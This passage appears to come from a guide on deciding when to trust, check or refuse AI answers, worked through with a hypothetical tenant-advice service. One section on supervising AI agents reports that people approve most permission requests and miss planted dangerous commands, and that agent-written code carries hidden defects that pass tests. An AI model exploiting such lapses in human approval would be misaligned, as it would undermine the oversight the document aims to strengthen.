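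For AI answers, the rule gives the threshold that Bańka and Chudziak apply to long documents. If $p$ is the chance that an answer is right, $V$ the gain from a right answer and $L$ the loss from a wrong one, using the answer unchecked is worth $pV-(1-p)L$ on average, and refusing it is worth nothing. Using it is therefore at least as good as refusing it when

$$p \ge \frac{L}{V+L}$$

Suppose a right answer is worth £20 to a tenant and a wrong one costs £100. An answer is then worth sending if its chance of being right is above 100/120, or 83%, so even a flagged answer, at 88%, is good enough. A wrong answer about an eviction deadline might cost £1,000, which raises the threshold to just over 98%. An unflagged answer, at 98%, narrowly misses it. Out of 100 such answers, the 98 right ones would gain tenants £1,960 and the two wrong ones would lose them £2,000.

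The service shouldn't give much weight to a £40 difference, because the 2% comes from a small sample and the £1,000 is a guess. The formula also assumes that a refused tenant loses nothing, which could be true if a law centre can help in time. If a refusal costs the tenant £10, the threshold falls to 990/1,020, or 97%, and the service should send the unflagged answer. When small changes like these reverse the decision, checking the answer is usually better.

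### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a check costs £4 and a caught error saves £100. Checking an answer before sending it is worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeds 4/100, or 4%. The staff should therefore check flagged answers, which have a 12% chance of error, but not unflagged ones, which have a 2% chance. For answers about eviction deadlines, a caught error saves £1,000, so the threshold falls to 0.4% and every such answer is worth checking.

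Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, derives the complete rule for readers of scientific papers, who can ignore a paper, verify it or trust it. With a checking cost of $c$, verifying is worth $pV-c$, because the reader pays for every check but uses only correct results. Applied to the housing service, this gives the following average values per answer:

| Answer | Use unchecked | Check first | Refuse |
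|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unflagged | £17.60 | £15.60 | £0 |
| Ordinary, flagged | £5.60 | £13.60 | £0 |
| Eviction deadline, unflagged | −£0.40 | £15.60 | £0 |
| Eviction deadline, flagged | −£102.40 | £13.60 | £0 |

The table assumes that the flag works equally well for eviction questions, which the service would have to test. Refusing is never the best option here, because it beats a £4 check only when an answer has less than a 20% chance of being right.

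The cost of a check matters as much as the error rate. A 20-minute lookup costs £4 if staff time costs £12 an hour. At £24 an hour, the threshold for ordinary answers doubles to 8%. Once a check costs more than about £17, checking is not worth the money for any ordinary answer, and the service can only send or refuse. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that this cost, more than the frequency of errors, limits where regulated firms can use AI. A tool that extracts fields from documents can be worth paying for even if people review everything, because checking a field takes much less work than finding it. When the work is mostly judgement, checking an output takes nearly as much work as making the decision.

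Checks are worth less when they miss errors. If staff catch only 80% of errors, checking an ordinary answer saves an average of £80 per error, and the threshold for checking rises from 4% to 5%. Staff also have to decide whether an answer that passes is good enough. Of 100 flagged eviction answers, 12 are wrong, and the check would miss 2.4 of them on average. Of the 90.4 answers that pass, 97.3% are right, which is below the 98% threshold, so they need a second check or a lawyer.

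Users can run a quick check on every answer to decide which ones to check thoroughly. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best policy has two cut-offs on the quick check's score. The user accepts answers above the higher cut-off, rejects those below the lower one, and thoroughly checks the rest. The housing service's flag has only one cut-off, so staff may spend time on very poor drafts when it would be better to start again.

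### Dividing 50 checks

By this rule the staff should check all 200 flagged answers, but they have time for only 50. Of the other 150, the service sends out the ordinary ones unchecked, since 88% exceeds 83%, and refuses those about eviction deadlines. In Kuhle's model, if output keeps growing while the time for checking stays the same, checks become scarcer and go to an ever narrower middle group, until readers accept or ignore nearly everything based on its author's reputation.

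If the service spent all 50 checks on flagged answers, it could not estimate its overall error rate. Here are four ways to divide the checks, assuming that staff choose at random within each group:

| Monthly checks | Errors found on average | Typical error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 flagged | 6 | No overall estimate |
| 35 flagged, 15 from all answers | 4.8 | 5.1 points from the 15 alone, 3.4 using all 50 |
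| 35 flagged, 15 unflagged | 4.5 | 3.1 points |
| 50 from all answers | 2 | 2.8 points |

Moving 15 checks a month from flagged answers to a random sample means catching 1.2 fewer errors a month, a loss of £120. The random sample is also much smaller than before, at 15 answers a month instead of 50. At the true error rate of 4%, all 15 answers will be right in 54% of months, compared with 13% for a sample of 50. After a year, 7 errors in 180 random checks would put the error rate between 1.9% and 7.8%, whereas 24 errors in 600 checks would put it between 2.7% and 5.9%.

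The third option recovers most of this precision because the staff can weight each group's error rate by its share of all answers. One month's estimate is still rough, since a single error among the 15 unflagged answers raises it by more than five percentage points.

The US tax agency has the same problem on a larger scale. It audits some taxpayers at random to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and others because they look likely to owe money. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) simulated different mixes of the two on audit records from 2006 to 2014, with 600 audits a year. Auditing only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment found $43.6 million, but the estimate of average underpayment was off by 16.4%. Auditing only at random found $12.7 million. When 10% of audits were random, the estimate was off by only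 6.1%, and the audits found $41.3 million, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

A 10% share would be too small for the housing service, because it would provide only five random checks a month, and in about 82% of months all five answers would be right. The simulated agency also had only about 60 random audits a year, but it estimated underpayment with a statistical model trained on all its audits. Its random audits mostly burdened people who had done nothing wrong, as 53% of them found less than $200. The housing service doesn't have that problem.

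The staff should also consider the stakes when dividing their checks. If 30 of the month's questions concern eviction deadlines, they should check those answers first and divide the remaining 20 checks among the others.

W. Edwards Deming, an expert on quality control, rejected sampling as a way to catch defects. As Baudin (2017) recounts, Deming's rule in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis* was to divide the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one. A factory should inspect everything if its share of defects is above this ratio, and nothing if it is below. Without a flag, the housing service's share of defects would exactly equal its ratio of 4%. But the service can apply the rule only if it already knows its share of defects, and it needs its random checks to find that out.

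### Where expected values mislead

Under the rule, 50 gains of £20 balance a £1,000 loss. That is reasonable for losses people can recover from, such as a wasted trip to the council office. But an eviction may leave a family without a home and force the children to change schools, and no number of correct answers to other tenants will undo that. The service may therefore decide that nobody's home should depend on an unchecked answer, even when the average result is positive.

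The person who decides whether to check an answer often doesn't bear the full loss if it is wrong. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how carefully to verify AI output for an institution with more at stake. Suppose a check takes effort that the housing adviser values at £4, and a wrong answer causes her only £10 worth of trouble with a complaint. She would check only answers with more than a 40% chance of being wrong, and since none of them are that likely to be wrong, she would check none. The service should set the threshold for checking based on the tenant's loss and give her time for the checks.

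Expected values also don't distinguish scattered errors from one fault repeated in hundreds of outputs. A system that gets 20 of 1,000 answers wrong every month has the same average as one with a 2% chance each month of getting all 1,000 wrong. The staff could call back 20 tenants, but probably not 1,000 before their deadlines. A tenant who goes to the law centre for a second opinion may get the same wrong answer if the centre uses the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work by Bommasani and colleagues on how systems built from shared components can exclude the same people.

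Even when most sources agree, they may be repeating the same error. In Kuhle's model, independent papers are each right with probability $q$, and the rest all copy one AI's answer. When the AI is wrong, the majority is still right only if the copied share is below $1-1/(2q)$. For example, if independent papers are right 80% of the time and the AI is wrong, the majority is wrong once copies make up more than 37.5% of the literature.

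A check is worth more than the simple rule implies when it can reveal a repeated fault. If checking one wrong answer leads staff to a repealed rule that caused 30 errors, the check saves £3,000. A check is therefore worth £4 even if the chance of finding such a fault is only 0.13%. The best time for these checks is just after an update, when the service can hold back the new version's first answers until staff have checked 50. Fifty random checks would miss a fault affecting 3% of answers about 22% of the time, but would almost certainly catch one affecting 30%.

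For some uses, nobody can collect enough evidence. Suppose a tenant asks whether a boiler that smells of gas is safe, and the service puts the loss from a wrong answer at £1 million and the gain from a right one at £20. It could then tolerate about one error in 50,000 answers. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low, staff would need about 150,000 checks without an error, which would take them 250 years. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) calculates that it takes 4.61 million successful tests to show a failure rate of one in a million with 99% confidence. It suggests that millions of tests are easy to run on small embedded programs. Housing advice is harder to test because a person has to work out the right answer each time.

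In such cases the service has to redesign the system or not use it. For gas smells, the service can show the emergency number before the model writes anything. For eviction deadlines, the model could collect the date on the notice from the user and pass it to a calculator that a housing lawyer has tested. If the tenancy is too unusual for the calculator, the question should go to a person the same day. If no one is available, the service shouldn't offer AI answers on eviction.

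### Supervising an agent

An AI agent might handle a tenant's whole case by searching the rules, reading the tenancy agreement, filling in forms and writing to the landlord. If this takes 30 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and every error carries forward, only 55% of cases will finish without an error. If the adviser had to approve all 30 steps, that would take much of the time the agent was meant to save.

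*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for deciding when an agent should pause for the user to check its work. Later checks mean fewer interruptions, but if something is wrong, the user has to search through more steps and the agent has to redo more of them. The model uses the chance that each step succeeds to compare the expected time for each possible checkpoint. In a test with simulated agents, 48 people finished shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks 13.5% faster with these intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 81% of them preferred the intermediate checks. But the model minimises time, so it doesn't distinguish a payment from a harmless click. Actions that nobody can undo need approval even where the model doesn't schedule a check.

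Approving individual steps also isn't a good safeguard, because people approve them too readily. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most requests are probably safe, but when 1,053 paid testers in an experiment each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects.

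Experienced users let AI agents run without approvals more often than new users do, but they also interrupt them more. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is everything the agent does after one instruction. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent.

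Longer turns could explain part of the increase in interruptions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that an instruction from a novice set off about five actions and one from an expert about 12. The report measured knowledge of the task, not experience with the tool. But if the two are correlated, experienced users who interrupt 9% of turns would interrupt less often per action than beginners who interrupt 5%.

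Independent data show less change. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to publish their logs. In sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate stayed stable over time. The study didn't follow users as they gained experience, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding. Users far more often let the agent finish and then objected, which they did after about 46% of instructions.

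Objecting to visible mistakes doesn't catch everything. Users objected about equally often whether the agent wrote nearly all of the code or none of it. Yet code written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, versus 0.12 for code people wrote themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, but users' objections didn't eliminate the gap in security flaws. The agent paused to clarify the task in only about 3% of turns.

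*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that those who gave agents more freedom tended to look less closely at requests and were no more likely to use other safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Respondents who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, so warnings alone may not help much.

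The housing service should therefore set limits before the agent starts and require approval only for a few important actions. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) blocks certain folders and commands in advance. Similarly, the service could give its agent access to only one tenant's file and no way to send anything. The adviser approves the agent's plan, reviews the case once the agent has established the facts, and reads the final letter before she sends it. A log lets her find where an error began. Few actions should need her approval, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions by agents using its models were irreversible. However, a model classified those actions, and housing cases may involve a higher share of irreversible ones.

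Someone at home can apply the same rule by counting minutes instead of pounds. If a chatbot has a 5% chance of giving the wrong train time and missing the train would mean an hour's delay, the expected loss is three minutes, so a one-minute check on the railway's website is worthwhile. If an agent books the journey, the user can let it compare trains but should check the date, station and price before it pays.

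## Correct over-reliance and under-reliance

Under the rule for accepting and checking answers, an adviser at the hypothetical housing service should send an ordinary unflagged answer and look up any answer about an eviction deadline. She over-relies on the system if she sends an eviction deadline without checking it because the last 20 answers were fine, and under-relies on it if she spends 20 minutes looking up an unflagged answer about the council's opening hours. She may do both in one afternoon, so telling her to trust the AI more, or less, won't solve the problem.

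Over-reliance and under-reliance both show up in the service's records. Staff are probably relying too much on the AI if they approve flagged answers within seconds or let planted errors through, and probably too little if they rewrite answers that were already right or research everything from scratch.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

AI advice makes people much less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult an AI model, which was almost always wrong.

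In one experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% of the time for those who could consult it. Across all the conditions that didn't pay for accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% with AI access. Some participants must therefore have given the AI's wrong answer in place of a correct one, not just in place of declining to answer. Where the researchers measured confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

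Payment for accuracy helped only a little. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and neither gained nor lost for answering "I don't know". With AI available, payment raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17% in the first, from 11% to 16% in the second and from 7% to 14% in the third. In the second, participants saw a reminder of the payment with every question, but those with AI still answered "I don't know" only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. At these rates, participants with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions and those without it about 3 cents, while answering "I don't know" every time would have lost them nothing.

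These accuracy figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong. The model was Step 3.5 Flash, and leading models often answered the same questions correctly, except for one about a character's vehicle. Fok and Weld judge reliance by what a person could expect beforehand, and by that standard a participant used to chatbots that are usually right had some reason to follow this one. If the housing system answers 100 questions to which an adviser would have said "I don't know", tenants get about 96 right answers and four wrong ones, which is usually better than getting no answers.

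The experiments suggest that people who are shown an answer seldom ask whether they know enough to judge it. This is a problem on topics an AI system handles badly, such as the lodger questions, where a quarter of the answers are wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right. The effect could be larger then, because people would have more reason to accept the answer.

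### Friendly answers

The tone of an answer can affect whether people believe it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which 477 people tried what they thought was a new AI health assistant. It gave false information in two versions, one more conversational than the other. Participants found the more conversational version more credible, even though some of the claims were absurd, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

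In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong was not enough to reduce trust. A button that let people check the evidence did reduce it, but only among those who clicked, who were nearly half of those offered it. They may have been more sceptical to begin with. And since the assistant was always wrong, the experiment can't show how such a button affects trust in right answers.

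In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that answered about half of them correctly. Some participants got a warm chatbot, which used emojis and openings such as "Amazing question!". Warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with a wrong answer, but had no measurable effect on whether they checked it.

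A warmer tone probably makes people agree with a chatbot more often whether or not it is right. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers, but the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and only just missed statistical significance. In the housing service, a warmer tone would therefore lead advisers to reject fewer of the 960 right answers, but also to let through more of the 40 wrong ones.

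Whether people checked depended mostly on their own habits. According to a browser extension that recorded page visits, 82 participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots less checked more, but whether the chatbot's answer was right made no measurable difference to how much people checked. People with high trust did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. A manager who tells everyone to check more may therefore burden the people who already check everything and fail to reach those who check nothing. It would be better to look at each adviser's record first.

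People who opened more ordinary web pages to check the chatbot's answers were no more accurate, perhaps because they stopped at the first page that agreed with it. Yazan and colleagues had picked questions on which online sources conflict, which made this likely. Participants who knew more about how chatbots work did better when the chatbot was wrong, and not significantly worse when it was right. Although this is a correlation, it is a reason to teach staff where the system fails instead of just urging caution.

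### Why attention lapses when errors are rare

At an error rate of 4%, an adviser who checks answers finds nothing wrong 24 times out of 25. People are bad at catching errors this rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people who watch for a rare signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and as their watch gets longer. For example, the image searchers in Wolfe's experiment missed far more targets when few images contained one.

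People also skip checks on purpose to save effort. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users about when they had accepted AI output without a careful look. One had checked at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This is partly sensible, because checking a reliable system is often a waste of time. But a short run of right answers is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that gets 10% of answers wrong has a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row right.

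Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 programmers each complete six tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct, visibly failed the automatic tests, or passed them despite a hidden defect. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. They usually didn't suspect the defects they missed, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of those cases. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on those where they caught it, although some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it.

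A visible failure may make people more alert only briefly. Programmers fixed 50% of the hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 defects came from six people, and some tasks were much harder than others. Averaged over all the task orders, programmers did no better after a visible failure than before one. The evidence is therefore weak and can't show how quickly alertness fades.

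The seven programmers who rated themselves advanced in the programming language fixed 57% of hidden defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. When advisers at the housing service review legal answers, their knowledge of housing law may likewise matter more than their practice with the tool.

The programmers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also more informative than their confidence. The 16 who caught one hidden defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught the defect. So it may be better to ask an adviser "How thoroughly did you check this?" than "How sure are you?".

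### Why people reject advice that is better than their own

Some people stop using a good system after they see it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion*. In one of their five studies, the task was to predict how well business students had done from their applications. Some participants first saw 15 of a statistical model's predictions with the real results, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for the next ten students.

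The model outperformed people in all five studies. Yet participants who had seen it perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform a person. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. But participants had to choose either the model or a person for all the predictions, whereas an adviser can accept one answer and reject the next.

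Later research suggests that the average reluctance is modest. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, even found that people prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from a person. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, that depends strongly on the context. A meta-analysis by Li also found a small and shrinking reluctance. A meta-analysis of 163 studies may explain why the results differ so much. According to MIT Sloan (2025), it found that people choose between AI and a human based on how capable they think the AI is and whether they feel the matter calls for personal treatment.

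*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how visible errors affect people's reliance on a tool that draws diagrams. The 577 participants saw ten examples, of which one, three or five were wrong. They could then bid for a chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. If they had expected the same success rate as in the examples and cared only about the average payout, they would have bid up to the amounts in the third column.

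| Errors in ten examples | Average bid | Bid that matches the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People bid less after seeing more errors, but their bids fell much less steeply than the success rate. They undervalued the best tool the most. Part of this undervaluation may have other causes, since participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so, or may have disliked the risk. The study had no human alternative, so it can't show whether people would have forgiven a person more readily.

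Outside the laboratory, AI errors reduce some people's trust much more than others'. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used language models, 49% said that such errors had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Some in the last group probably lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of an error.

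People also reject good advice because they overestimate their own skill. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes a 2023 study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. Suppose the housing adviser believes she gets 2% of questions wrong unaided, when the true figure is 10%. She will trust herself over a system with a 4% error rate, and telling her that rate won't help, because she is wrong about her own.

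### When refusal is not a mistake

Some people have good reasons not to use an accurate system, such as when checking it takes too much work. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) describes this problem for public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, and AI tools that search video evidence. A tool might miss a decisive detail in blurry footage. To rule that out, a lawyer would have to watch hours of video, and the tool would no longer save any time. A defender who refuses the tool for this reason is following the acceptance rule correctly, because the possible loss is large and checking takes too long. The paper presents this as a problem for designers to work on, so the refusal might not be justified forever.

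People also avoid AI for reasons unrelated to error rates. A few of Ryser's participants didn't use language models at all, and one explained, "You are allowed to use your brain more yourself." Another avoided them for university work to be sure of doing it personally. Dietvorst and colleagues list older objections to algorithms, including that they are dehumanising, that they can't properly consider an individual, and that it is unethical to leave important decisions to them. A tenant facing eviction may want to speak to someone who can be held responsible for the advice.

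Researchers who count every rejection of a more accurate algorithm as an error assume that people want only accuracy from a decision. That assumption is reasonable when participants predict exam results for a bonus, but not always in legal advice. Still, an adviser who refuses all help from the AI on principle can harm other people, for example if tenants wait three weeks longer as a result. The service could let tenants decide whether they want a person, and let advisers work without AI where this doesn't delay anyone.

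The service can find out which kind of refusal this is by asking the adviser what would change her mind. If she would use the system at an error rate of 1%, her objection is about reliability, and the service can show her its measurements. If no error rate would persuade her, more statistics will not address her objection.

### Remedies that reduce one error and increase the other

A remedy should help people tell right answers from wrong ones. If it only makes them more suspicious, they will reject many right answers for each wrong one they catch. Suppose an adviser goes through 250 ordinary answers, ten of them wrong. As before, a right answer is worth £20 to a tenant and a wrong one costs £100. The table compares two remedies. The first is a warning that makes her reject a random tenth of the answers. The second is a quoted rule that lets her catch 60% of the errors but also leads her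 to reject 1% of the right answers.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Gain over accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 10 | 0 | £0 |
| General warning | 9 | 24 | −£380 |
| Quoted rule | 4 | 2.4 | £552 |

The quoted rule would still be worthwhile after accounting for about £200 of staff time. The warning does harm even though it reduces the number of wrong answers accepted, as intended.

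*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. It lists seven studies with a positive effect, five with a negative effect and six with no clear effect. Several of the negative effects came from circumstances, such as a harder task or a poor first impression of the AI, so the counts don't show how often remedies work. Second opinions and designs that make people think for themselves were among those with a positive effect. Common types of explanation and displays of the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, so professionals might respond differently.

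**Deciding before seeing the advice.** Cognitive forcing designs make people think about a problem before or while they get advice. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people liked it less than interfaces that demanded less effort. If people dislike a step, they may start skipping it once nobody is watching.

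Writing down an answer first also shows the adviser where she and the system disagree. Suppose she does this quickly for the month's 200 flagged answers, of which 24 are wrong, and is wrong herself 10% of the time. If her errors are independent of the system's, they will disagree on about 39 answers, including about 22 of the 24 errors. She can look up all 39 within the service's limit of 50, whereas checking 50 flagged answers at random would find only about six errors. If she is wrong 30% of the time, they will disagree on about 70 answers, including about 17 of the errors, and checking 50 of those 70 will find about 12.

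The method fails for errors that she and the system share, such as an outdated notice period. It also works only if she looks up the disagreements instead of insisting on her own answer. The system is right in about 18 of the 39 cases, so an adviser who overrates herself would replace those right answers with wrong ones.

**Second opinions.** A second opinion works in a similar way, but the adviser doesn't have to answer first. In Yazan's experiment, people who tended to consult other AI sources were more accurate. But the same person did no better on questions where they consulted more of them, so the people who tended to consult them may simply have been more capable users. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a colleague or an official source is a better second opinion.

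**Incentives.** Marcoccia's payments made people follow wrong advice less often, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people were more careful when the rewards were larger. But Marcoccia's participants could only gain by ignoring the AI, because it was almost always wrong. With a system that is right 96% of the time, the same payments might lead people to reject more right answers. A service that penalises advisers only for errors that reach tenants gives them a reason to look up everything. The service should also count how often advisers reject right answers.

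**Feedback on past results.** The programmers in Dissanayake's study saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the next three. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the rise. When they missed a defect, they were still about as confident as they had been before the feedback.

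Feedback can also cause under-reliance. In the experiments on algorithm aversion, people turned away from a model after they saw its errors. The service should therefore show an adviser her own error rate next to the system's, which also addresses the overconfidence that He and colleagues found. This may not be enough, since some of Dietvorst's participants had seen both records and still avoided the better forecaster.

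Giving people some control over the result may help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports from three studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. The housing service could let advisers freely edit the wording of an answer but ask them to cite a rule when they change a deadline, since an adviser who is less accurate than the system might otherwise introduce errors.

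**Planted errors.** Planted errors give staff something to find during training, as the extra targets did for students in Becker's experiment. If alertness fades within a task or two, as Dissanayake's small result may indicate, the service should spread planted errors over the month instead of using them all in one training day.

However, planted errors can make the system look less accurate than it is. If five of the 50 answers an adviser reviews contain planted errors, she will see about seven wrong answers, or 14%, although the true rate is 4%. Anthis's results suggest that she would then value the system less. The service should tell her soon afterwards which errors it planted, remove them before anything reaches a tenant, and report the real error rate separately.

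**Warnings.** *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about using chatbots for health questions. Of the 500 American participants, 116 saw only the usual line "AI can make mistakes". The others first read a series of cards, each with a specific risk, an example conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with the response.

The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones. But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. That confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants who knew more about AI did become more confident, while those who knew less lost more trust and did not become more confident.

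The cards helped people somewhat in making the right distinctions. People became less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help with impairments, but not for companionship. Zhou and colleagues measured only attitudes and never had participants accept or reject an answer, so lower trust could mean that people would catch more errors, or that they would also turn down good advice, as the adviser in the table did. For the housing service, a warning about lodger questions is safer than a general one, because it directs suspicion to the answers that are most often wrong.

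**Compulsory approval.** Requiring a person to approve every answer doesn't ensure that they read it. Islam and colleagues had 63 people try an AI tool for reviewing research literature that pauses at several points for the user's approval. Afterwards, 35% reported high trust in its summaries without further checking. Participants had used the tool for only about 15 minutes, and the survey recorded their opinions rather than their behavior. An approval step would be more useful if it asked for something that requires reading, such as the date of the rule that settles the question.

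Someone who uses a chatbot at home can write down their own answer before they ask, even if only "I don't know". If the chatbot disagrees, or if they had no answer and the matter is important, they look it up. They can also ask for a plainer tone, though this may not change much, since Yazan's participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm. After one bad mistake, they can check ten other answers before deciding whether to stop using the chatbot.

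## Test whether reliance has become appropriate

Once the hypothetical housing service has trained its advisers and changed what they see on screen, it has to find out whether they now rely on the system appropriately. Asking them how much they trust the system and counting how often they accept its answers are both easy, but neither shows whether they accept the right answers.

### Why trust scores and agreement rates are not enough

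People's stated trust in AI only weakly predicts how much they rely on it. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described AI as shallow, weak at mathematics and prone to making things up, but they still relied on it heavily, apparently because an AI is socially easier to approach than an expert. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust in a conversational AI, and only trust in its competence predicted whether people followed its advice. People whose trust in its competence was one standard deviation higher relied on it only about a fifth of a standard deviation more.

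*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a better questionnaire, a three-question scale by McGrath and colleagues. Its scores changed when a system became more or less trustworthy, and predicted whether people intended to rely on it. The service could use such a scale to see whether advisers notice a change, for instance after it fixes the lodger answers. But a high score is desirable only if the system is trustworthy.

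One could therefore subtract a score for the system's trustworthiness from a score for the user's trust. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (*CRiDiT*, 2026) built a chatbot that does this throughout a conversation, and logged 144 steps over 15 sessions. Both scores were only estimates. The trustworthiness score started from a general benchmark, not from evidence about the task, and then depended on an observer's ratings. The chatbot also used stricter thresholds for riskier situations, but still did not respond according to risk. Ding and colleagues conclude that such a system should work from the evidence itself instead of two scores derived from it.

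Agreement rates don't show whether people reject the wrong answers or the correct ones. If one adviser rejects exactly the 40 wrong answers among the month's 1,000 and another rejects 40 correct ones, both agree with the AI 96% of the time. Agreement can also rise without making decisions more accurate. In a Wisconsin trial of a risk-scoring formula for bail hearings, judges' decisions matched the formula's recommendation in 70% of hearings when they hadn't seen it and in 75.5% when they had, but their decisions were no more accurate (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). Chat logs contain even less information, since they record what users say next but mostly not what they believe or later decide, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out.

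The accuracy of final decisions would distinguish the two advisers, and 16 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured it. But an adviser who accepts every output without reading it is also right 96% of the time, so high accuracy may only mean that the system is usually right.

### Three ways to count appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in these experiments. The traditional view, used in ten of them, compares the AI's advice with the final decision. The appropriateness view, used in another ten, also includes what the person thought before seeing the advice. It counts only cases in which only the person or only the AI was right at first. The dominance view, used in two, is based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision, and has a name for every combination.

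| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
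| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

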